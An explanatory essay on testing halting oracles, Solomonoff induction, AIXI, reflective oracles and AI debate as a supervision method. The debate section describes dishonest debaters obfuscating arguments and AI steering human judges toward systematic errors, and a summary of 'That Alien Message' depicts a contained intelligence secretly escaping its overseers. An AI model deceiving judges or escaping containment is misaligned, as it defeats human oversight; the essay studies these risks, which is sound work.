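### Testing a halting oracle

In *Crystal Ball Theory* (2004), the logician Harvey Friedman imagined that aliens had left a sealed device in the Nevada desert. A user types in a Turing machine with at most 100 instructions, and within moments the screen shows whether the machine will halt. The aliens guarantee the first 1,000 answers. Friedman asked how anyone could test the device without opening it.

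People could test the device on programs whose behaviour they already know. If the device wrongly reports that a program never halts, running the program will eventually expose the mistake, though the wait may be impossibly long. But running a program can never confirm that it doesn't halt. That requires a proof, which the aliens might also have.

Good tests can still expose some fakes. A fake might run each program for an enormous time and report that the program never halts if it hasn't stopped by then. The six-state machine that Kropitz found would expose any such fake that fits in our universe, because mathematicians can prove that the machine halts, although no physical computer could run it to the end. A fake that also used mathematical proofs would pass this test.

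Martin Davis, the critic of hypercomputation, doubted that such a device could settle mathematical questions. In *Harvey Friedman's "hyperaliens"* (2004), he said he could probably write a program within Friedman's limit that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. He asked whether anyone would accept it as a proof if the screen showed that the program never halts. He thought it would be different if the aliens explained how the device worked. Friedman replied under the same title that suitable tests could make the device's answer more convincing than anything in science or engineering outside mathematics. He thought an explanation might not make it any more convincing.

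Timothy Chow answered with another story in *Re: Harvey Friedman's "hyperaliens"* (2004). A second group of aliens arrives and warns that the first are charlatans who studied human mathematics and stored the right answer to every question people can check. The newcomers offer an ordinary computer 10^100 times faster than ours. Chow saw no real difference between believing one group and believing the other.

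In *Crystal Ball Theory/more* (2004), Friedman proposed choosing the test programs at random, so that the aliens could not have prepared for them. He also suggested asking the second group to name a program that the first device gets wrong. He was confident that subtle arguments from probability could show the device was genuine, but did not supply any.

Random tests would expose a device that only stores a list of answers to famous problems. They would be less effective against Chow's charlatans, because the device could safely be wrong about exactly those programs whose behaviour people cannot determine. Any finite set of tests has a finite list of correct answers, so an ordinary machine containing that list would pass.

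Interactive proofs do not avoid this problem, for a general reason given in the LessWrong discussion of the chess-solving aliens. Any conversation with a verifier has a limited number of possible questions and replies. A large enough finite computer can work through all of them and find the replies most likely to convince the verifier, so success never shows that a single prover is more than a finite computer.

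In *Re: Crystal Ball Theory/more* (2004), Chow agreed that people could check much more than they could compute. They could ask the device whether a program halts within 10^100 steps and demand a proof that a verifier can check by reading it in a few randomly chosen places. They could then use the device with little fear of deception. But Chow thought this belonged to ordinary computing, since it shows only that the device is very fast. That would be enough for most practical purposes.

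### Can the evidence support belief in an oracle?

The cryptographer Wei Dai used a similar story to question whether any formula can capture how people learn from experience. In *is induction unformalizable?* (2005), aliens sell sealed boxes that they say can solve the halting problem, answering one question per hour. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of and find no errors. Many people want to buy one, but the AI that protects the Earth from interstellar fraud forbids it. The AI assigns zero probability to the existence of halting oracles, so it attributes every correct answer to luck.

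Dai's AI uses the universal distribution, the basis of Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction. The method considers every program that could have produced the observations so far and gives shorter programs more weight. No program can reproduce a halting oracle's answers in every case, so the oracle is not among the method's hypotheses. Dai considered adding programs that can consult an oracle, but such a method would assign zero probability to the next oracle up. He also tried hypotheses written in the language of set theory, but these would still exclude a device that could decide every statement of set theory.

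Yudkowsky gave the main reply to Dai's *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (2009). He argued that the method is meant to predict as well as any computable reasoner could, including one who reasons about uncomputable things, and that it does not assume a computable universe. If human reasoning is computable, some program in the collection makes the same predictions about the box as people do. A commenter on the LessWrong post added that the method's total score never falls more than a fixed amount behind that of any computable predictor.

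This reply undermines part of Dai's story. A program can predict that the next answer people check will be right without solving the halting problem, so the AI would not keep expecting the box to fail and might well let people buy the boxes.

Another commenter on the post described a case that seems harder. Instead of a box, the aliens sell a sheet of paper with what they say are the first thousand binary digits of Omega, the number that encodes the answers to all halting questions. People soon confirm the first few digits, and their descendants confirm a few more. The commenter claimed that people would grow more confident in the sheet, but that Solomonoff induction would still give the next digit a 50% chance of being right because Omega's digits are random.

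That figure seems wrong if the method's data include the sheet. A very short program predicts that each digit people work out will match the one on the sheet. If the digits had come from coin tosses, the chance of ten matches in a row would have been only 1 in 1,024, so the method would soon favour the short program.

The number on the aliens' sheet can be only partly checked. If it is too low, the running total from halting programs will eventually pass it, but the total will never reveal that a number is too high. Proofs would not help much either, because Chaitin showed that a set of axioms can determine only a limited number of digits. The aliens could therefore calculate the first few digits correctly and choose the rest at random.

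The remaining disagreement is about answers that nobody will ever check. On one view, people can only hold computable hypotheses about such a device, such as "it will pass every test that we manage to run". An AI could rely heavily on the device on that basis without ever concluding that it was a halting oracle. People can design tests that would eventually reveal any error in an ordinary program, but no series of tests can do this for a halting oracle.

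The opposing view is that scientists routinely extend simple laws beyond the cases they have tested. If the box passed every test for centuries, it might be more plausible that it was an oracle than that it was wrong only where nobody could check. This argument is strongest if a well-tested physical theory explains how the box works, which supports Davis's request for an explanation. Correct answers alone are much weaker evidence, since a very fast computer with good mathematics would also give them.

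### Debate between AI systems

Friedman's suggestion of using one group of aliens to expose another resembles a method for supervising AI that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. They suggested training AI systems by having two of them debate a question in front of a human judge. The judge rewards the winner, so each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

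Chess shows why debate can help. Suppose one system claims that White can force a win from a certain position, and the judge plays too weakly to tell. That system plays White against a second system. If both play perfectly, White wins exactly when the claim is true, and the judge only has to recognise checkmate. Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that debate between perfect players can settle any question in PSPACE for a judge who can run only polynomial-time checks. Interactive proofs can settle the same class of questions by having the judge ask one system random questions instead of relying on an opponent.

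*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a more practical example. One AI writes a large piece of software and another looks for faults. The second AI claims that a function returns the wrong value. The first traces through the steps, and the argument narrows to which version of a code library is in use. The judge can check that without understanding the rest of the software.

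Real systems do not play perfectly, which leads to the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into many hard subclaims, at least one of which is false. The opponent may know there is a mistake but be unable to find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that such arguments arose naturally in earlier debate experiments. A previous solution required debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge, which loses the advantage of narrowing the argument down.

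Their new method gives the two systems different jobs. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, assigns each a probability of being true. Alice must then choose a subclaim and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. If neither of them can find the flaw in Alice's argument, Bob can still win by giving her subclaims low probabilities, because Alice won't be able to show that any particular probability is wrong.

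Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this with not much more computation than Alice uses. They also prove that an honest Alice can win if she has a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of its subclaims change slightly. An argument with 1,000 steps that must all be correct is not stable. If each step is 99.9% likely to be right and errors are independent, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being right. The same small doubt about each test would hardly affect a case for a program's reliability that requires most of 1,000 tests to pass.

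The method rejects true claims that have only unstable arguments, so it gives up some usefulness for safety. The first version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and they co-wrote the revised version of July 2026. The guarantee covers average performance over a range of questions, not every debate, and it applies only if training produces debaters that play close to their best strategies.

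Brown-Cohen and colleagues make their largest assumption about the judge. They represent human judgement as an oracle that answers each simple question in one step and always gives the same answer. Their theorem counts a claim as correct if an argument based on those answers supports it. Stability allows for some imprecision, but not for a mistake that judges make consistently. If people reliably find a certain kind of bad plan attractive, as Stephens-Davidowitz feared, an AI could win debates by steering judges towards that mistake.

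Debate may still reduce this danger, because people judge small, specific points instead of entire plans, and an opponent can warn them about the mistake. We cannot use complexity theory to find out whether that is enough, because it depends on human psychology. Most experiments so far have used language models as both debaters and judges. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report some encouraging results from these experiments, but the results provide little evidence about how human judges would perform.

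## What are agents with unlimited computing used for in theory?

Theorists use agents with unlimited computing to work out what ideal reasoning would be, leaving aside how long it would take. The best-known example is AIXI, a mathematical agent that learns about an unknown world by considering every program that could be generating it. Nobody could build AIXI, but studying it has exposed problems that faster computers would not solve. For instance, AIXI cannot represent a second agent like itself, or its own hardware as part of the world.

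### What Poe did not know about chess

Unbounded analysis is the study of programs that could run only on an unphysically large computer or a hypercomputer. Yudkowsky's main example is chess. In 1836 the writer Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, must have a person hidden inside it, but he also wrongly argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that a machine could do arithmetic because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas in chess no move follows necessarily from the position and the opponent may do anything.

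In 1950, Shannon published the idea that Poe lacked. A program can list every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on until every line of play has ended, then work backwards to find the move that does best against the best replies. No computer in our universe could finish this search, so Shannon also described a practical substitute, which looks a few moves ahead and scores the resulting positions by counting pieces. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, after programmers had added other ideas, such as a way to skip lines that cannot affect the choice of move.

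Yudkowsky concludes that someone who cannot write a program to solve a problem even with unlimited computing does not yet understand what the program has to do. Poe, for example, did not understand how a machine could choose a chess move, so faster gears would not have helped him. Trying to write the program is a good test of understanding. A philosopher might discuss the "ideal goodness" of a chess move at length, and only notice when writing the code that they don't know how to calculate it.

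This is a sound point about understanding, but a weaker guide to what people can build. Companies have trained language models to hold conversations, although nobody could have written out the rules of a good conversation beforehand. Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with making AI safe, and a program that works for unknown reasons is less reassuring for that purpose. He says nobody knows how to write a program that would be a benign AI, even if it ran on a computer larger than physics allows.

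### Predicting with every program

An agent in an unknown world has to predict what it will observe next. Solomonoff induction, the method behind Dai's story of the sealed boxes, does this with a single formula:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over every program p whose output begins with x

Here x is the data so far, written as 0s and 1s, and |p| is the length of the program in bits. In words, M(x) is the probability that a computer would print something beginning with x if coin tosses supplied its program. To predict the next digit, the method compares the totals for the two possible continuations:

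P(next digit is 1) = M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1))

Suppose the data are 010101 and, to keep the example small, that only three programs fit them.

| Program | Length | Share of total weight | Next digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print 01 over and over | 10 bits | 16/18 | 0 |
| Print 010101, then only 0s | 14 bits | 1/18 | 0 |
| Print 010101, then only 1s | 14 bits | 1/18 | 1 |

The shortest program is four bits shorter than the other two, so it gets 2⁴ = 16 times the weight of each. The next digit is therefore 0 with probability 17/18, or about 94%. If a 0 appears, it rules out the third program, and the next digit is then 1 with probability 16/17. In the full method, infinitely many programs fit any data, but the long ones have little influence.

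Solomonoff induction learns quickly if a computable process produces the data. Leike and Hutter (2015) report in *On the Computability of AIXI* that if a predictor that already knew the true probabilities would make E errors, Solomonoff induction makes at most about E plus a multiple of √E. If the informed predictor made 10,000 errors, Solomonoff induction would make at most about 10,000 plus a multiple of 100.

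No program can calculate M(x) exactly, because some programs print part of the data and then keep running without printing anything, and no general method can determine whether they will ever print more. As with Chaitin's Omega, a computer can only approximate the value from below, by running all the programs in parallel and adding to the total as more of them print the data.

### From prediction to action

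Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, extended this method from prediction to action in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. His agent, AIXI, interacts with a world in turns. On each turn it chooses an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward r. It assigns a weight w(ν) to every possible world ν that a program can generate, with simpler worlds weighted more heavily, and combines their predictions:

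ξ(percepts ‖ actions) = Σ w(ν) · ν(percepts ‖ actions), summed over every such world ν

The double bar means "given that the agent takes these actions". If the agent acts until turn m, its choice on turn t is

aₜ = argmax Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₜ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

Each "max" ranges over the agent's possible actions on one turn, and each Σ ranges over the percepts that might follow. The "argmax" picks the first action of the best plan. AIXI searches the tree of possible futures much as Shannon's program searches the tree of chess moves, except that it averages over what the world might do instead of taking the worst case.

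Suppose an agent has ten presses on a machine with a red button and a blue one. Red always pays 6 points. The agent gives 30% of its weight to worlds in which blue always pays 10 points and 70% to worlds in which blue pays nothing. For a single press, red is better, because blue is worth only 3 points on average. Ten presses of red would earn 60 points. But if the agent tries blue first, it learns which kind of world it is in and can use the better button for the other nine presses. It then earns a total of either 100 or 54 points, for an average of 67.8. AIXI would therefore press blue first, without needing a separate rule for experimenting.

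*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) points out that unlimited computing does not make AI trivial. It makes perfect chess and NP-complete problems easy, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because nobody has defined these tasks exactly. Hutter offers AIXI as a definition of the whole AI problem, and says there are strong arguments that it is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible.

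That claim needs qualifying, because the weights depend on the programming language used to measure a world's simplicity, so no choice of weights is completely neutral. AIXI can also fail to learn. If it believed that pressing the blue button might permanently end its rewards, it might never press it and so never discover that the button was harmless. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) notes that agents of this type do not always approach the best possible behaviour when the range of worlds is very wide.

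Hutter also defined AIXI-tl, a version that a finite computer could run. It considers every program of at most l bits that chooses an action within t steps. Each program also estimates its own future reward, and AIXI-tl accepts a program only if it has a proof that the program never overestimates. On each turn, it takes the action chosen by the accepted program with the highest estimate. By Hutter's measure, AIXI-tl is more intelligent than any other agent with the same limits on time and length.

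AIXI-tl takes about t × 2^l steps for each action, after an enormous initial search for proofs. When l is 333 bits, or about 42 typed characters, 2^l is more than a googol. Yudkowsky gives AIXI-tl as an example of a finite computation that needs a computer too large to physically exist.

### How uncomputable is AIXI?

Leike and Hutter used the levels of halting oracle to measure how far AIXI lies beyond ordinary computers. They argue that an ideal can guide practical research only if it is limit computable, since otherwise no finite amount of computing would approach it. Limit computable means that some ordinary program can keep revising its answer and get as close as desired to the right one, although nobody can tell when it is close enough. A level-1 halting oracle can compute everything in this class.

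AIXI in its original form fails this test if it plans for an unlimited future. One obstacle is ties. If two actions are equally good, a program that calculates their values ever more precisely can never confirm that the difference is exactly zero rather than very small. Either action would be fine in a tie, but the definition requires the agent to choose the better action whenever there is one, however small the difference. An agent that accepts any action within some small margin ε of the best avoids this problem.

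The other obstacle is the original formula for future reward, which effectively counts only futures in which the world produces percepts for ever. Determining whether a program does so requires a level-2 oracle. Leike and Hutter replaced this formula with a recursive one, which adds up rewards turn by turn. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the new formula is preferable even apart from its computability because, unlike the old one, it correctly maximises expected reward.

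| Version of AIXI, with an unlimited future | Exactly the best action | Within ε of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Original formula | A level-3 oracle is enough; level 1 is not | A level-2 oracle is enough; level 1 is not |
| Recursive formula | A level-2 oracle is enough; an ordinary program is not | A level-1 oracle is enough; an ordinary program is not |

Only the version in the bottom right corner is known to be limit computable, which means an ordinary computer could approach its choices, but with no guarantee about how long this would take.

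### Uncertainty about mathematics

Solomonoff induction and AIXI also assume that the agent knows what every program it considers will output. This is a form of logical omniscience, which ordinary probability theory assumes too.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the assumption with the 87,653rd digit of π. Most people do not know this digit, but could find it by calculation alone. Before calculating it, they would naturally give a 10% probability to its being a 7, but the laws of probability rule this out. Under those laws, if one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. If the digit is a 7, that is a mathematical truth, so every other truth implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect reasoner must therefore be as sure about the digit as about 1 + 1 = 2.

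Garrabrant and colleagues propose a way to reason without this assumption. They treat a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents stands for a belief of 30%. A slow, reliable process proves theorems one after another. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount of money.

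A share in the statement "the nth digit of π is a 7" pays $1 if the statement is true. If the price stayed at 15 cents, a trader could sell one share for each of a thousand digits and collect $150. About a hundred of those digits would be 7s, so the trader would pay out about $100 and keep about $50. The trader could repeat this to make an unlimited amount of money, so a logical inductor must eventually bring the price to about 10 cents, assuming there is no quick way to predict the digits. It does this long before anyone calculates those digits.

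The same criterion applies to Goldbach's conjecture. The price of its share approaches $1 if the conjecture has a proof and $0 if it is false. If it is true but unprovable from the reasoner's axioms, the price settles in between.

Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets the criterion and could run on an ordinary computer. It simulates a growing collection of traders and sets prices they cannot profit from. However, the researchers describe it as impractical. It wastes computing power and makes no decisions, even about which questions to think about next. Most of its guarantees apply only in the distant future, so it might give poor answers for a very long time.

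### Two agents that try to predict each other

Many real environments contain other agents, but AIXI cannot represent an agent as capable as itself. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) explains that AIXI is harder to compute than any of the worlds it considers. Its hypotheses therefore don't include a world with a second AIXI in it.

If two programs each try to predict the other by running it, each must simulate the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. More computing power does not solve this. Wyeth and colleagues compare the problem to a scene in William Goldman's *The Princess Bride*, in which Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups holds poison by guessing what his opponent thinks Vizzini thinks.

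*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses the game of matching pennies as an example. Two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins if the choices match while the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that know each other's code and can predict each other perfectly. If the first will choose heads, the second will choose tails. The first can predict this and will choose tails instead, which contradicts the assumption that it will choose heads. Giving the players a halting oracle does not help, because they could use it to predict ordinary programs but not programs that also use a halting oracle.

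Their solution is a different kind of oracle, which can answer questions about programs that consult the same oracle. Each question has the form "does program M output 1 with probability greater than p?" The oracle must say yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

This freedom removes the contradiction in programs like Contrary, which Turing used to prove that no program can solve the halting problem. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle would be wrong if it always answered yes, because the program would always output 0, and wrong if it always answered no, because the program would always output 1. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1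 with probability exactly one half, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly in that case.

In matching pennies, let p be the probability that the first player chooses heads, and q the probability that the second does. The first player's chance of winning is q with heads and 1 − q with tails, so it should choose heads if q is greater than one half. It finds this out with one question to the oracle. The second player asks whether p is less than one half, and chooses heads if so. Only one pair of probabilities is consistent:

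1. If q were greater than one half, the first player would always choose heads. The second would then always choose tails, which would make q zero.
2. If q were less than one half, the first player would always choose tails. The second would then always choose heads, which would make q one.
3. So q must be exactly one half, and the same reasoning shows that p must be too.

Each player therefore chooses at random, using randomness from the oracle's answers, and neither runs the other's code. Choosing this way is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every equilibrium of a game there is an oracle that produces it.

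Some of this success comes from the oracle, not the agents. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road can both keep left or both keep right, and each arrangement is an equilibrium. Agents with the same reflective oracle will coordinate, but only because the oracle's answers have in effect already determined which side they take.

### Learning about other learners

In *Reflective Oracles*, each agent already has a description of the world and of the other players. The problem is harder when agents have to learn how the others behave. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players in a repeated game who learn by updating probabilities eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium, provided that each initially gave some probability, however small, to what the others really do. Kalai and Lehrer called this condition a grain of truth.

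The condition is easy to meet in small cases. Suppose two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, and each expects the other to cooperate until some unknown round and then defect, or to defect forever after any defection. The best response to these expectations is a strategy of the same type, so both players' expectations can be correct. A wide class of strategies with this property is much harder to find, because the best response to a class often falls outside it.

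Wyeth and colleagues extend a solution that three researchers in this field first published in 2016. Their class of strategies contains every one that a program with a given reflective oracle can carry out. It includes all computable strategies and the best responses to any reasonable beliefs about the class. They prove that players with such beliefs will approach a Nash equilibrium in a known repeated game. If the players don't know what game they are in, or even that others exist, they can still approach one by using Thompson sampling. Each player picks one possible world at random, according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that world were real, and then picks again. Players using this method explore more than AIXI would.

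Dean Foster and Peyton Young had earlier given a reason to think such results were impossible. In matching pennies, a player has a reason to randomise only if heads and tails look exactly equally good. If small random amounts are added to the payoffs, the two options are almost never exactly equal, so the players stop randomising and become either predictable or mistaken. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their theory does not allow payoffs to vary by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make the two options exactly equal. The reply is valid, but it shows how much the theory depends on the oracle.

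Reflective oracles are less remote than they might seem, because some are limit computable. The assumption that all the players use the same oracle is more doubtful. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify for people in general, but tentatively suggest that it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

Other recent work applies the same tools to agents that predict themselves. Self-AIXI is uncertain about its own future behaviour as well as the world, and chooses each action by predicting what it will do afterwards instead of planning every step. Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to show that such an agent can have consistent beliefs about itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) objects that Self-AIXI still models itself separately from its environment. It proposes agents that treat themselves as part of it, and introduces a variant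 of reflective oracles to support them.

### Agents with unequal powers

Theorists can also avoid the circle by making the agents unequal. Yudkowsky describes an agent X, which has the stronger proof system, and an agent Y, which has the stronger halting oracle. Y's oracle can settle questions about programs that use X's oracle, so Y can predict X directly. X cannot predict Y this way, but it can prove general facts about Y.

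For example, X might reason with the usual axioms of set theory, and Y with Peano arithmetic, a set of axioms about whole numbers. Set theory is strong enough to prove that everything provable in Peano arithmetic is true, so X can trust any conclusion Y proves without knowing what Y will conclude. X could not do this if both used the same axioms, because by Gödel's theorem a consistent system cannot prove even its own consistency.

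Nobody supposes that real agents would have such powers. The arrangement is a convenient way to describe a relationship that also occurs between ordinary minds, where one party cannot foresee what a cleverer one will do but can still have good reasons to rely on it. It cannot represent equals, so reflective oracles are better for modelling two players of matching pennies with the same abilities.

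### How an idealisation can hide the problem

A theorist who assumes unlimited computing may accidentally remove the difficulty that needed explaining. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that designs a successor and wants it to keep the same goals. With enough computing power, the AI could simulate the successor exactly and check everything it would ever do. This solves the stated problem but teaches nothing, because the AI would have to be larger than its successor, and the point of building a successor is usually to get something more capable. Yudkowsky regards a paper that was too easy to write as a warning sign. The remedy is to add the missing difficulty as a requirement. In this case, the AI must be able to approve a successor without knowing exactly what it will do.

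Theorists can also name the difficulty without solving it. AIXI's formula does not account for actions that damage the agent itself, such as dropping an anvil on its own head. Someone might add a term for "the expected value of all effects on the agent's own hardware", but unless they also explain how to calculate it, nobody could write the program, even for an unlimited computer.

The anvil is a problem for AIXI because the theory places AIXI outside the world it acts on. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons and has no reason to think the game is running their brain. A real AI would run on hardware that obeys the same physics as everything else, and it could damage or improve that hardware. AIXI has no hypotheses in which either happens.

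The most direct fix is to have the agent predict its own actions and percepts together, as one long sequence. People had generally assumed that this would fail. Wyeth and Hutter tested the assumption mathematically and got mixed results. They considered a very simple world that repeats each of the agent's actions back to it. For some sequences of actions, this kind of predictor never becomes reliably confident that the next percept will match the last action.

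These sequences are uncomputable, and the proof assumes that an adversary chose them. The agent's own choices might never produce one, so it is not known whether the repaired agent would fail in practice. Wyeth and Hutter also show that adjusting the predicted probabilities to add up to one lets the predictor learn any world without randomness. They consider a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle more promising, because it can include itself among its hypotheses. But this version still has unlimited computing, so it is unclear how it would treat a chance to improve its own hardware or code.

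### Should the theory start from limited agents?

Some critics think it is a mistake to start by analysing agents with unlimited computing. One of them argued to Jessica Taylor, who helped invent reflective oracles, that a theory that begins with a hypercomputer mostly leads to paradoxes and to results that need an even stronger hypercomputer. He thought that AIXI was cheating, and that AIXI-tl was hardly better because of its astronomical running time. He also cited the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that paradoxes often arise when people pass to an infinite limit too early in an argument. The critic added that theories of how people think with limited time and memory explain facts about real minds that unlimited models can only treat as irrational.

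Taylor replied that the methods she wanted to study do not need a true hypercomputer. An unbounded method should be a limit of bounded ones, so that a large enough ordinary computer can approximate it as closely as anyone likes. Her examples were Solomonoff induction and finding a proof of a statement if one exists. She also argued that nobody knows how an AI could work out what its operator values from the operator's behaviour, even with a perfect method of learning from data, so it would be silly to refuse to use such a method in theory before solving the part of the problem that it leaves open.

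Leike and Hutter's results make it possible to apply her standard exactly. AIXI with its original formula fails it, as the critic might have expected, but the near-optimal recursive version passes. Reflective oracles also answer his complaint about ever stronger hypercomputers, because a program with a reflective oracle can reason about other programs at its own level.

But a limit may be too far away to guide what a real computer should do. Taylor gave an example of this problem. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide whether to make a puzzle that has a solution or one that does not. An unlimited reasoner would solve the puzzle. Someone bad at such puzzles should probably say there is a 50% chance of a solution, and after an hour's work should move away from 50% only as far as that work justifies. Logical induction comes closest to describing such judgements, but it guarantees very little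 about what a reasoner should believe after one hour.

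## How far would perfect knowledge of physics go?

AIXI has unlimited computing power but starts out knowing nothing about its world. Suppose an agent instead knew the exact laws of physics from the start. It could settle some deep scientific questions, such as what happens inside a black hole, but it still couldn't find a lost aircraft or tell whether it will rain in two months. Laws describe how things change, so to predict a particular event, the agent would also need to know the current state of the world. In many cases, a tiny error in that knowledge would soon ruin the forecast.

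### Laplace's three assumptions

*Superintelligence is not omniscience* quotes an essay on probability in which Laplace describes an intelligence that knows the laws of nature and the present state of the world, and is "sufficiently vast to submit this data to analysis". For such a mind, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain". His model was astronomy, where people had used Newton's laws to calculate the past and future positions of the planets. He thought human minds would keep approaching this intelligence but always remain infinitely far from it.

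Laplace therefore also assumes enough computing power to work out what follows from the laws and the state. His three assumptions contribute very differently to answering the four test questions.

| What the agent has | The secret key | Goldbach's conjecture | Flight 370 | Weather in 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact laws | No | No | No | No |
| The exact present state | Yes, if anyone has stored the key | No | Yes | No |
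| Laws, state and enough computing to apply them | Yes, if anyone has stored the key | Not guaranteed | Yes | Yes, if the laws leave nothing to chance |

Knowing the exact present state of the world would be very useful on its own, because it includes the position of every shipwreck and the contents of every computer. But physicists are much further from having it than from having the laws. The known laws already cover nearly everything in daily life, including air and water, and the main gaps concern extreme conditions such as the early universe. Perfect laws would therefore do little to improve weather forecasts. A perfect description of the air would help far more. The atmosphere contains about 10^44 molecules, and at 200 bits for the position and motion of each, the description would fit in a planet-sized memory, but nobody could take the measurements.

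Even with all three, an agent might not reach Laplace's certainty. On the usual account of quantum mechanics, the laws give only probabilities for some events, such as when a radioactive atom will decay. On the many-worlds account, every possible outcome happens in some branch of the universe, so an agent could predict all the branches but could not tell an observer which outcome they would see. Heninger and Johnson leave this debate aside because their argument would hold even if the laws were deterministic.

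### Short laws and a long address

In *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky explains why an agent can learn so little about any particular place from the laws of physics alone. He uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given pattern, however long the program takes to run. He supposes, as a placeholder, that the true laws fit into 500 bits. A 500-bit program could then produce the whole universe, including every region of space and every quantum branch, so the universe's complexity would be only 500 bits.

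A program that prints only the Earth has to be much longer, because it must also specify which part of the universe to print. Yudkowsky compares this to the difference between giving directions to a city and to one grain of sand on one of its beaches. He thinks finding the Earth among so many quantum branches would take about as much information as listing the positions of all its atoms.

His argument also assumes that the universe began in a state that is easy to describe and that every branch is real. If only one history is real, the program must contain the result of every chance event, and even the universe as a whole has a very long description. The laws do not single out the Earth in either case.

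Finding Flight 370 takes little information once the planet is known. The oceans cover about 3.6 × 10^14 square metres, or 36 billion squares 100 metres on a side. The answers to about 35 yes/no questions would identify the right square, but none of those answers can be deduced from the laws of physics.

Unlimited computing would not answer these questions either. A simulation of a large enough universe would contain many planets with the same satellite signals and debris as ours but with the wreck in different places, and the agent would need more observations to tell which one it was on. Yudkowsky likewise argues that looking at the stars helps people work out where they are, but would teach them little mathematics that they could not learn by simulating an equally large universe with their eyes closed.

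### Three frames of a falling apple

An agent that does not know the laws of physics must infer them from observations. Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) suggests that an ideal reasoner would need very few observations.

The story is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is as gifted as Einstein. One day, stars begin to brighten and dim, one per second, in a pattern aimed at the Earth. The signals stop after about seven weeks, at 4,194,304. People notice that they form a grid, and after years of work, two theories survive. In one, the grid is a picture of objects in five-dimensional space, and in the other, it is the state of a simple computing process. A second grid arrives ten years later, and its first 128 signals rule out the second theory. The third grid shows how the objects accelerate.

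The senders turn out to be slow, rather dim beings who are running our universe as a simulation. Humans secretly gain access to the senders' internet and build tiny machines in their world. The whole process takes three days in the senders' time. The humans stand for an AI, and the senders for the people who think they have it safely contained.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time, by the third frame. It would be actively considering the theory, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. A single frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

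Yudkowsky states a limit on what any reasoner can learn from data: on average, one bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. A repetitive message contains no more information than its compressed version, and a bit provides no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. But an uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels contains about 7.4 million bits, far more than the 500 he allows for the laws of physics.

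In 2023 the computational physicist titotal examined this claim in detail. He accepts that a superintelligence could learn a lot from the first few frames. If the apple turned slightly, the shift in its markings would suggest a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame could show that its speed was changing. After that, each frame would add less, because the twenty-first frame of a steady fall would show almost nothing new.

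His main objection is that the video contains almost no evidence of what causes the fall. In Newton's theory all masses attract one another, but two falling apples do not visibly approach each other. If each weighs 0.1 kilograms and they are half a metre apart, the force between them is about 2.7 × 10^-12 newtons, which would move each apple by roughly a tenth of the width of an atom in one second. By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, several billion times as hard. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed heavy lead balls, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

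The agent would also have simpler explanations to choose from, such as that the ground pulls on everything with a constant force, or that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 10^25 times as massive as anything in the picture. The agent would need still finer evidence, such as the slow drift of Mercury's orbit or the slight bending of starlight near the Sun, to prefer Einstein's theory to Newton's. The two theories' predictions for an apple near the ground differ by only about one part in a billion.

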